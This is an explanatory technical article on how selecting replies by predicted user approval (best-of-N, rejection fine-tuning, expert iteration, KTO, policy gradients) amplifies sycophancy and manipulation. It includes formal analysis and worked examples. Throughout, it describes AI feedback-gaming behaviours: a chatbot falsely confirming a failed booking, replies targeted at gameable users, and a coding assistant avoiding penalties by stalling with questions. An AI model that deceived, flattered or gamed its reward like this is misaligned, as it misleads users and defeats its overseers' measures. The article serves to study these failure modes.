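# Best-of-N and Rejection Sampling Against User Approval as a Source of Manipulative Outputs

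## What does it mean to select answers by predicted user approval?

A language model defines a probability distribution over replies, so two samples answering the same question will usually differ. In best-of-N sampling and related methods, a system draws several replies, scores each one, and keeps those with the highest scores. In mathematics and programming, the score can measure whether the answer is correct. In ordinary conversation, it usually estimates how much people like the reply, and people sometimes like flattery or a comforting falsehood better than the truth. Much of the research on that problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the score. Selecting among replies is a cruder method, and in its simplest form it requires no training.

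Suppose a user asks a travel chatbot to book a flight to New York. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error, but the user sees neither the call nor the error. The model drafts four replies: an admission that the booking failed, a false confirmation of the flight, an attempt to discourage the trip because of the weather, and a change of subject, in which it asks for more travel details as if it had not yet tried to book. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, saw all four kinds of reply when they trained models on the ratings of simulated users.

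Suppose users would rate the admission 2 out of 10, the false confirmation 9, the discouragement 6 and the change of subject 3. These numbers are illustrative, but users in the experiment also tended to punish admitted errors and reward false claims of success.

### Approval given and approval predicted

An approval signal is any measure of how much a user likes a reply, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a rating, a choice between two replies, or whether the user comes back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding assistant, Composer, into a reward, and tracks whether the assistant's edits stay in the code and whether users write back dissatisfied.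 These signals vary in how closely they follow the user's real interest. Code that stays in a project has probably done something useful, while a heart may only mean that the message was warm. A signal can also be recorded too early to reflect that interest, as when the traveller rates the false confirmation on reading it, before discovering the problem at the airport.

A system that selects a reply at inference time, while the user is waiting, cannot use the user's actual approval, because the user has not read anything yet. It has to use an estimate, which usually comes from a reward model (some papers call it a preference model). This is a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$, which is higher for replies that people are likely to prefer. Han and colleagues built theirs from a small Llama model and a million examples, each containing up to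 ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user left a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users went on to give.

In the booking case, selection can go wrong even when the reward model predicts approval accurately. If its training data come from travellers who cannot see failed tool calls, it will correctly predict their misplaced approval of the false confirmation and give that reply a high score. Selection can also go wrong because the model predicts approval badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that drawing more candidates makes it easier to find replies that exploit a reward model's errors.

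Training happens after the conversation, so it can use approval that users have actually given. But developers often still predict approval at this stage, because many replies have no rating. Users left a heart on only about 0.1% of the messages in Meta's data, and a traveller who read the false confirmation never rated the other three drafts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces that partly solve this problem by letting users choose between outputs. ChatGPT has at times shown two replies side by side, and the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures.

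Users also differ from annotators, whom developers pay to compare or grade replies. Annotators follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users want. Users rate replies without pay and only when they choose. They seldom reward a refusal, so Meta's reward model marked down some appropriate refusals. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

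For manipulation, what each judge knows probably matters more than the guidelines. An annotator who reads the whole record, including the tool error, can catch a false confirmation that the traveller cannot. The model also has different information about each judge. Williams and colleagues point out that it generally has none about the annotator who will grade it, so training can favour only the tricks that work on annotators on average. But a user's messages and stored history give clues about that particular user, so harmful replies can go selectively to "gameable" users, those who can be brought to give positive feedback by harmful means. This contrast weakens when annotators hold the conversation themselves. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy.

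### What each procedure does with the four drafts

In **best-of-N**, the system draws $N$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the base policy, which is the model's distribution over replies before any selection or further training. It computes $r(x, y_i)$ for each and outputs the reply with the highest score. Here $N$ is 4 and the traveller reads the false confirmation. Selection doesn't change the model's weights, which is why *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes best-of-N as an inference-time method. If the selection step were removed, a later traveller would get a single random draft, quite possibly the admission. Best-of-N can only output replies that the base policy drafted, so if the false confirmation had not been among the four, the traveller would have read the discouragement. A larger $N$ raises the expected score but requires more computation, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*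 (2026) starts from this trade-off.

**Rejection fine-tuning** builds the selection into the model. In Lambert's account, the developer chooses prompts and a reward model, samples many replies to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations), ranks them, and runs ordinary supervised training on the top-ranked replies. The model learns to imitate the false confirmation, and the developer discards the other three drafts. Training does not penalize the admission directly, so it becomes less likely only because the false confirmation becomes more likely.

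A developer can keep the best reply to each prompt, or pool all the replies and keep the best overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four replies to each, pooling selects two replies to one prompt and none to another. If a booking failed and all four drafts were honest and scored 2, selecting by prompt would still train on one of them, while pooling would drop the conversation. Pooling would therefore gradually remove honest accounts of failure from the training data.

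In **expert iteration**, the developer repeats rejection fine-tuning over several rounds, each time sampling from the newly trained model. By the second round, more of the model's drafts contain false confirmations. Williams and colleagues used a variant in their early experiments. They sampled conversations, scored each by its simulated user feedback, fine-tuned the model on those above a cut-off, and started again. Because they selected among conversations, no user had to compare four drafts.

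**Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)** also uses losing replies. Its training loss applies to single replies labeled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt. In the main experiments of Williams and colleagues, the top sixteenth of conversations supplied the good examples and the bottom sixteenth the bad ones. If only the highest and lowest of the booking drafts get labels, KTO makes the false confirmation more likely and the admission less likely, and the other two drafts are not used in that round. Williams and colleagues call their training reinforcement learning in the broad sense of training on a reward, but KTO is not a policy-gradient method.

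Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjust the model's weights along an estimate of the gradient of expected reward, and every draft contributes to that estimate. GRPO compares each draft's score with the group average, which is 5 here. The false confirmation scores 4 points above the average and the discouragement 1 point above, while the change of subject scores 2 points below and the admission 3 points below. The update makes drafts above the average more likely and drafts below it less likely, with a stronger effect for larger differences. The discouragement therefore becomes slightly more likely, although best-of-N rejected it.

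The size of the scores therefore affects policy-gradient training, while best-of-N uses only their order. If the false confirmation had scored 6.1 instead of 9, best-of-N would still have output it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training.

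The literature uses "rejection sampling" for several different procedures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it is a common name for best-of-N, while Lambert uses it for fine-tuning on the selected replies. It can also mean accepting every reply that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 5 would let through both the false confirmation and the discouragement.

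In statistics, where the term originated, rejection sampling accepts each sample with some probability. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how to imitate a target distribution $q$ with samples from an easier distribution $p$ by accepting each sample $x$ with probability $q(x)/(M\,p(x))$, where $M$ is an upper bound on $q(x)/p(x)$. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) accepts a reply with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's score, $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the remaining candidates, and a larger $\beta$ makes lower-scoring replies more likely to be accepted. With $\beta = 3$, one pass over the booking drafts always accepts the false confirmation and accepts the admission about one time in ten.

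The term "best-of-N" can also be misleading. Han and colleagues use it for a training step that updates the model on the winning reply out of $N = 4$, so their method is related to expert iteration.

### Sycophancy, deception, manipulation and feedback gaming

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when correction or criticism is due. None of the four drafts quite fits this definition. If the traveller had said that twenty minutes was plenty of time to change planes in Chicago, and the chatbot had agreed, that would have been sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the degree to which replies endorse the user's stance when that stance is false.

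In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find broad agreement that deception involves an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false. The false confirmation has that effect, whether or not it was intended. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation can also work with true statements. The claim that the weather in New York is terrible, for example, may well be true.

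Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues describe it by whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They think covertness is probably necessary, since influence that a person notices and accepts is persuasion. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, are more doubtful because guilt trips can manipulate people without hiding much.

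Feedback gaming is narrower. It means getting positive feedback in ways that do not serve the user, such as deception or manipulation. Williams and colleagues preferred the term to the older "feedback tampering", which to them suggested deeper and more lasting changes in the user. All the booking drafts except the admission count as feedback gaming. The change of subject closely resembles something Composer, a commercial coding assistant, once did. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function could not penalise code it had not written. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

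Intent is the element that is hard to apply to selection. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. In best-of-N, the base policy may produce its drafts without regard to approval, and the reward model only scores them, so neither has to plan to mislead the traveller. One could then call the false confirmation an accident, and there is a case for excluding accidents from the definition, since it would otherwise cover a system that takes a harmful action once while exploring at random.

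But selection systematically outputs a false confirmation whenever one gets the top score, and the traveller arrives at the airport without a ticket whether or not the system planned it. An output can thus be manipulative in effect without any intent in the system. Lawyers may still want to establish someone's intent, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing it from the designers' aims or the product's foreseeable effects.

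One question is whether the choice of procedure changes the strategies that emerge. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to be "method-agnostic" because they trace it to imperfect feedback. In their early runs, expert iteration gave results similar to KTO, though more slowly and less reliably. Shapira and colleagues are more cautious about the earlier evidence, which often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or both caused sycophancy to increase.

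The other question is how much depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring replies. In best-of-N, the pressure depends on $N$. In expert iteration, it also depends on the fraction of replies kept and the number of rounds. Researchers compare procedures using KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the base policy. They also look for overoptimisation, which begins when more pressure on a reward model raises its score but lowers the true quality of the replies.

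## Why would choosing the best-liked answer favour manipulation?

Selecting replies by predicted approval makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour is overrepresented among the base policy's highest-scoring replies. Shapira and colleagues prove this for best-of-N and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, using the same fixed reward model for both. They focus on sycophancy, but the proofs apply to any numerical feature of a reply, $g(x, y)$. In the booking example, $g$ could be 1 if the reply falsely confirms the flight and 0 otherwise, so its average would be the rate of false confirmations.

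### How best-of-N reweights the drafts

For a given prompt $x$, the reward quantile $U(y)$ of a reply $y$ is the probability that another reply sampled from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. A reply at the 90th percentile has $U = 0.9$.

Suppose the first of $N$ drafts is $y$. It wins if each of the other $N-1$ drafts scores no higher, and because the drafts are independent, this happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. The winner could equally well have come in any of the $N$ positions, so the distribution of the reply that the user reads is

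$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\,U(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

Best-of-N therefore multiplies each reply's base probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With $N = 16$, the multiplier is 16 for the best possible reply, 13.8 at the 99th percentile, 3.3 at the 90th and about 0.0005 at the median. Replies below roughly the 83rd percentile become rarer.

To find the effect on $g$, one averages $g$ with these multipliers and subtracts its average under the base policy. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $U^{N-1}$ averages $1/N$, and the difference simplifies to

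$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

This is Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues. The covariance is calculated over the base policy's own replies, so a developer could in principle estimate it before selecting anything, by sampling replies, scoring them and labelling whether each one shows the behaviour.

For a yes-or-no behaviour that the base policy shows with probability $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average of $U^{N-1}$ among replies with the behaviour and its average among the rest. At $N = 2$, the whole expression reduces to $2p(1-p)(q - \tfrac12)$, where $q$ is the chance that a random reply with the behaviour outscores a random one without it. If a chatbot falsely confirms bookings 10% of the time, and false confirmations beat other replies in 80% of pairings, best-of-2 raises the rate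 to 15.4%. At larger $N$, the result depends less on typical pairings and more on the highest-scoring replies.

The multiplier cannot exceed $N$, because $U$ is at most 1. A reply that the base policy produces once in a thousand attempts therefore reaches the user at most 16 times in a thousand under best-of-16, however high its reward-model score.

### Tied scores

The proof assumes that, with probability 1, one draft scores higher than all the others. A reward model with finely graded scores nearly meets this condition, but one that grades replies in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will produce frequent ties, and then the formula fails. If every reply had the same score, every $U$ would be 1 and the formula would multiply every probability by $N$, so the probabilities would sum to $N$ instead of 1.

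Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the multiplier that applies when the system breaks ties at random:

$$w_N = \frac{F^N - F_-^N}{F - F_-}.$$

Here $F$ is the share of base replies that score no higher than the given reply, and $F_-$ is the share that score strictly lower. As the tied group shrinks, $w_N$ approaches $N U^{N-1}$. The change in $g$ is then $\mathrm{Cov}(g, w_N)$, so the same argument holds with $w_N$ as the weight.

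The numerator, $F^N - F_-^N$, is the probability that the winning score falls in a given group. This happens when all $N$ drafts score at or below that group but do not all score below it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the same expression for individual replies with distinct scores.

Ties limit the effect of selection, because replies with the same score keep their relative proportions from the base policy. If an honest reply and a flattering one share the top score, drawing more drafts will never favour the flattering one. Beirami and colleagues give the simplest case, a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n outputs the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and the KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Many papers had used the formula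 $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for this divergence, but it keeps growing with $n$, and Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound.

### The target of reinforcement learning

Developers who train on a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

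where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so more pressure towards high scores. (In the acceptance formula for statistical rejection sampling given earlier, a larger $\beta$ had the opposite effect.) The policy that maximises this expression is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy and makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi_\beta$ into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

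So the ideal result of training is also a reweighted base policy, with $e^{\beta r}/Z$ in place of $N U^{N-1}$. The same steps as before then give Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big).$$

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in $g$ is close to $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. A yes-or-no behaviour therefore becomes more common when replies with it have a higher average reward than replies without it, and rarer when they have a lower one. Theorem 2 extends this to a distribution of prompts. If the covariance is positive on average across the prompts, the behaviour becomes more common overall for every $\beta$ up to some threshold, even though it may become rarer on particular prompts.

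Under either procedure, a behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the replies that get the most weight. The two procedures give the most weight to different replies.

### Ranks and magnitudes

The exponential weight depends on the distances between scores, which best-of-N ignores. For scores without ties, Choi and colleagues show that best-of-N is exactly an exponential weighting, with the logarithm of the quantile in place of the reward and $N-1$ in place of $\beta$, because $N U^{N-1}$ equals $e^{(N-1)\log U + \log N}$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) find the same correspondence in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, where they derive a training objective that imitates best-of-N. They also note that both methods return the base policy under no pressure and output only the top-scoring reply under unlimited pressure.

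Between those extremes they can differ a lot. Suppose a base policy gives an honest reply with probability 0.7, a flattering one with 0.299 and an extreme manipulative one with 0.001, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The tie-corrected formula gives the best-of-16 column below. The last two columns apply the exponential weight, first with $\beta = 1$ and then with $\beta$ lowered until the KL divergence matches that of best-of-16.

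| Reply | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-16 | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β ≈ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 70% | 0.3% | 3% | 42% |
| Flattering | 1 | 29.9% | 98.1% | 3.5% | 33% |
| Extreme | 10 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 94% | 25% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

With $\beta = 1$, exponential weighting selects the extreme reply about 94% of the time, compared with 1.6% for best-of-16. Best-of-N would need around 2,750 drafts to reach 94%, and its KL divergence would then be about 6.3 nats. Much of the difference between those two columns therefore comes from how much optimization pressure each method applies.

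The comparison at 1.2 nats is fairer, and the two procedures still differ greatly. The exponential weight produces the extreme reply about fifteen times as often as best-of-16, but 42% of its replies are honest, compared with almost none for best-of-16. Which procedure is worse depends on whether one worries more about routine flattery or about rare, severe manipulation. Choi and colleagues warn that rules with equal KL divergence can affect quality differently, and the same caution applies to manipulation.

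If the extreme reply's score is lowered from 10 to 2, best-of-16 behaves exactly as before, because the order has not changed. Under the exponential weight with $\beta = 1$, the extreme reply's share drops from 94% to about 0.5%. This share depends on how far the top score is above the others, which a reward model is unlikely to get right.

Developers usually train reward models using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one reply to another are $e$ raised to the difference in their scores. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, which a developer can check with a few hundred comparisons. A lead of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, which no ordinary dataset could confirm. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) go further in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and argue that preference judgements alone determine the order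 of rewards but not the distances between them. On that view, the exponential weight depends on distances that the data never determined, and best-of-N has the advantage of ignoring them.

Ignoring the size of scores is harmful when the large ones are deserved. Suppose half the base policy's replies are flattering and always score 1. Of the honest replies, 95% score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually helpful, score 30. The honest replies have the higher average, 1.5, so the exponential weight makes flattery rarer at every $\beta$. But best-of-2 raises flattery from 50% to 72.5%, because a flattering reply outscores an honest one in 95% of pairings.

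More pressure can also reverse the same procedure's effect on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which sycophantic replies always score 1 and corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 5% of corrections score 10 and the rest score 0, corrections average 0.5, so weak pressure favours sycophancy. Above a $\beta$ of about 0.14, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate the exponential average and sycophancy falls below its starting rate. With best-of-N, starting from an even split, sycophancy climbs to about 86% at $N = 5$, then falls below 50% at $N = 28$. It is equally possible for honest replies to score higher on average while a few sycophantic ones score highest of all. That case is more worrying, because a test at small $N$ would show sycophancy falling even though it rises at larger $N$.

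A reply's rarity does less to keep it from being chosen under the exponential weight than under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues say that a base policy confident in its knowledge leaves almost nothing to amplify, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds for best-of-N at moderate $N$, because best-of-N multiplies a reply's probability by at most $N$. But in the table, $p(1-p)$ for the extreme reply is only about 0.001, and the exponential weight still raises that reply's probability to 94%, because its weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

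Score magnitudes can matter when selecting replies as well as in training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that draws $n$ replies and picks one at random, with a parameter $\lambda$ controlling how strongly the choice favours higher scores. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed $\lambda$, its KL divergence from the exponentially weighted distribution, the ideal target of reinforcement learning, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With enough drafts, an operator could thus approach that target without changing the model's weights. With 16 drafts, the extreme reply would appear in only 1.6% of batches, so soft best-of-n could output it at most 1.6% of the time.

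In special cases the two weights agree. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-N comes to match the KL-constrained optimum for long sequences if $N$ grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two densities for a single output to find when the distributions coincide. Equating the formulas shows that $\log U$ would have to rise linearly with the reward. The scores in the table are far from that pattern, since the reward rises by 9 from the flattering reply to the extreme one while $U$ rises only from 0.999 to 1.

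Gui and colleagues also calculate how efficiently best-of-n produces preferred replies for a given amount of drift from the original model. With finely graded scores, its output beats a single random draft with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 94% of the time at $n = 16$. That is within one percentage point of the highest win rate any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. They present this as a reason to use best-of-n, which is right if the reward measures what users need, but the method is just as efficient at finding flattering replies if the reward favours flattery.

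### Targeting users without training the policy

If the reward model receives information about the user, selection can direct harmful replies at gameable users even when the policy has learned nothing about users.

Both theorems hold separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes the conversation so far, so the quantile $U$ compares drafts by their scores for this particular user. If two users would reward different things, the same draft can rank highest for one and lowest for the other.

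In a hypothetical case, two travellers' bookings fail. For each of them, the base policy drafts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false confirmation 10% of the time. The first traveller has been trusting throughout the conversation, and the reward model predicts that he will rate the false confirmation highly. The second has mentioned that she checks every booking with the airline, and the reward model predicts that she will rate it poorly. Under best-of-16, the first traveller reads a false confirmation if at least one of the 16 drafts is false, which happens 81% of the time. The second reads one only if all 16 are false, a chance of one in ten million billion. The policy's weights and distribution of drafts are the same for both travellers.

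Here the reward model, rather than the policy, has learned to distinguish the travellers. If it received only the reply, it would rank the drafts identically for both travellers, and they would face the same risk. Meta's reward model receives the conversation as well as the reply, so it has the kind of input that such targeting needs.

A model needs only the user's stated opinion to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue, and that a reward model can learn this preference even from a dataset that covers both sides. Best-of-N would then tend to select answers that agree with someone who calls climate change a hoax and with someone who exaggerates its effects. Checking the pooled answers for political slant might not reveal the problem, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

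This targeting is cruder than what a trained policy might manage. Selection can still multiply a draft's probability by at most $N$, so it cannot regularly deliver a personal appeal that the base policy almost never drafts. But many base policies use the conversation when they write, and some of their drafts to a lonely user may already exploit the loneliness, in which case selection only has to pick those drafts.

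If a developer ranks replies across users, as in the pooled form of rejection fine-tuning, the ranking also affects how much each user contributes to the favoured examples. Choi and colleagues observe that exponential weighting over a pool of prompts and replies shifts weight towards the prompts whose replies tend to score highly. A user who gives top ratings to pleasant falsehoods would therefore supply a larger share of those examples.

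### Assumptions behind the theorems

Theorem 3 describes best-of-N exactly, apart from the treatment of ties. Theorem 1 describes an ideal that training may not reach. It assumes the optimiser can choose the best distribution for each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one user's approval also changes the replies that others receive. Shapira and colleagues expect algorithms such as PPO to approximate Theorem 1's formula only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. Both theorems' formulas multiply the base policy's probabilities, so a reply with zero probability under that policy stays at zero, and neither formula covers new strategies discovered during real training.

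Best-of-N selection amplifies whatever preference the reward already contains and has no built-in tendency towards manipulation. If the reward model in the table gave honest replies a score of 1 and flattering ones a score of 0, best-of-16 would output an honest reply about 98% of the time and a flattering one practically never. The extreme reply would still appear 1.6% of the time, because its score would still be the highest. Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for sycophancy to the human comparisons from which the reward is learned, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a false belief from the reward before optimising.

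## How much does the strength of selection matter?

If no two drafts ever tie, the KL divergence between best-of-N's output and the base policy depends only on $N$. It is the average, over the replies that the system outputs, of the logarithm of the multiplier $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is a reply's reward quantile:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U].$$

The winning draft's quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$ between 0 and 1, so $\log U$ averages $-1/N$, and

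$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 0.19 nats at $N = 2$, 1.84 at $N = 16$ and 7.3 at $N = 4{,}096$. Once $N$ is large, each doubling of $N$ doubles the computation but adds only about 0.69 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound because a real language model can produce the same reply twice. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ if every reply has a distinct score and the base policy gives no single reply a probability above $\delta$. For long replies, where no exact wording has a probability above one in a million, the error at $N = 16$ is below 0.0005 nats. For prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 drafts. Coarse scores also make it loose, which is why best-of-16 moved the distribution by 1.2 nats instead of 1.84 in the earlier example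 with three possible scores.

The true divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues plot it for a policy with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are about equally likely. The divergence levels off once the system reliably finds the best of the four common outputs, then climbs again as $N$ approaches 10,000 and the rare one starts to appear. An operator who raised $N$ from 20 to 200 would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that raising it further was harmless.

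### Where manipulative replies fall in the ranking

The same KL divergence can mean more manipulation or less, depending on how highly users rate the manipulative replies relative to the others. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's replies are manipulative and that no two replies tie.

If manipulative replies always outscore the rest, the user reads one whenever at least one of the $N$ drafts is manipulative. This happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, the highest that any reward model could produce.

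Now suppose the manipulative replies all score in the top tenth, where they are spread evenly and make up a tenth of the replies. The winner comes from the top tenth with probability $1 - 0.9^N$, and one in ten of those winners is manipulative. The rate of manipulative winners is therefore $0.1(1 - 0.9^N)$, which never exceeds 10%.

Manipulative replies could also get middling scores. If they make up a tenth of the replies between the 45th and 55th percentiles, the rate is $0.1(0.55^N - 0.45^N)$. Best-of-2 leaves it at exactly 1%, but by $N = 16$ it drops to about 1 in 150,000.

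| N | KL divergence (nats) | Always highest | A tenth of the top tenth | Middle of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 8.1% | 0.0007% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | practically 100% | 10% | practically 0 |

The KL divergence in each row is the same for all three cases. At 64 drafts, the outputs are 3.17 nats from the base policy whether 47%, 10% or practically none of them are manipulative.

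As $N$ grows, the rate of manipulation approaches the share of manipulative replies among the very highest-scoring ones, which may be above or below the base rate. Even with best-of-16, half of the outputs come from the top 4.2% of the base policy's replies. With best-of-4,096, half come from the top 0.017%, or about 1 reply in 5,900.

This makes strong selection hard to test in advance. At $N = 2$, the first two cases give 2.0% and 1.9%, and a developer would need a very large sample to tell them apart, although at $N = 256$ they give 92% and 10%. The developer could instead inspect the top-scoring replies, but collecting 100 replies from the score range that supplies half of best-of-4,096's outputs would take about 590,000 drafts per prompt.

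Small rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being manipulative, the chance of at least one manipulative reply in ten is just under 10%. If the system instead uses best-of-16 at every turn and manipulative replies always score highest, the chance rises to 80%.

### Repeated rounds of training

Few companies would generate 4,096 drafts for every message. Training can reach the same pressure much more cheaply, because repeated rounds of selection multiply.

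Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a reply from the base policy scores at most $s$. The best of $N$ independent drafts scores at most $s$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(s)^N$. If a developer trains a new model that reproduces the best-of-N outputs exactly, its scores follow $F^N$, and applying best-of-N to that model gives $(F^N)^N = F^{N^2}$. After $T$ rounds of selection and exact training, the scores follow $F^{N^T}$, the same as best-of-$N^T$ on the original model. If ties are broken at random, replies with equal scores keep their relative proportions in every round, so the whole distribution of replies also matches.

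Repeated rounds of best-of-16 work like a knockout tournament, where the best of 16 winners, each from its own group of 16, is the best of all 256 entrants. Three rounds therefore equal one round of best-of-4,096. The developer draws 16 drafts per prompt in each round of training, and afterwards the model needs only one draft per message. If manipulative replies always score highest, their share rises from 1% to 15% after one round, 92% after two and almost 100% after three. If they make up a tenth of the top-scoring tenth of replies, their share reaches 8% after one round and stays at about 10% after that.

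In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this identity. They tested it on news summaries, training a small model to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 drafts from a fixed starting model. In each case the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller $N$. When they instead used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and periodically replaced the starting model with the current one, the reward kept rising. Google DeepMind used a version of the method for several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1. That version trains the model to imitate the best of two drafts from a moving average of its recent weights, so the developer never chooses a final $N$. It also includes a policy-gradient term, so it is not purely a selection method.

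The identity holds only if training copies the winners' distribution exactly, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. In the summary experiments, Sessa and colleagues found that supervised training on the winners alone raised reward quantiles more slowly than training that included the policy-gradient term. Three rounds of plain rejection fine-tuning on the best of 16 drafts therefore probably exert less pressure than best-of-4,096. The identity also does not account for generalisation from the winners, which may cause a habit learned on some prompts to appear on others where selection never favoured it.

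Repeated rounds of best-of-16 also differ from true best-of-4,096 when a reply is rare. With 1,000 prompts and 16 drafts for each, a reply that the base policy produces once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 15% chance of appearing in the first round, so that round's training data will usually contain no example of it. True best-of-4,096 could raise the same reply's frequency to about 4%.

The reward model must also rank replies the same way in every round. Developers often retrain it between rounds on fresh feedback, which could correct an early mistake, or reinforce it if the new raters have the same blind spots.

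A developer can also keep a fixed fraction of the replies instead of one winner from each group. Beirami and colleagues show that keeping only replies above a score threshold produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the share kept. Keeping the top sixteenth therefore gives $\log 16 = 2.77$ nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The threshold is stricter because it excludes every reply below the top sixteenth. Best-of-16 has to output one of its drafts even when all 16 fall below that line, which happens 36% of the time.

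Each round of keeping the top sixteenth adds 2.77 nats, for totals of 2.77, 5.55 and 8.32 after one, two and three rounds, compared with 1.84, 4.55 and 7.32 for best-of-16. If 1 in 100 of the original replies are manipulative and these always score highest, 16% of the replies kept after one round are manipulative, about the same as with best-of-16. After two rounds all of them are, because only the top 1 in 256 of the original replies survive.

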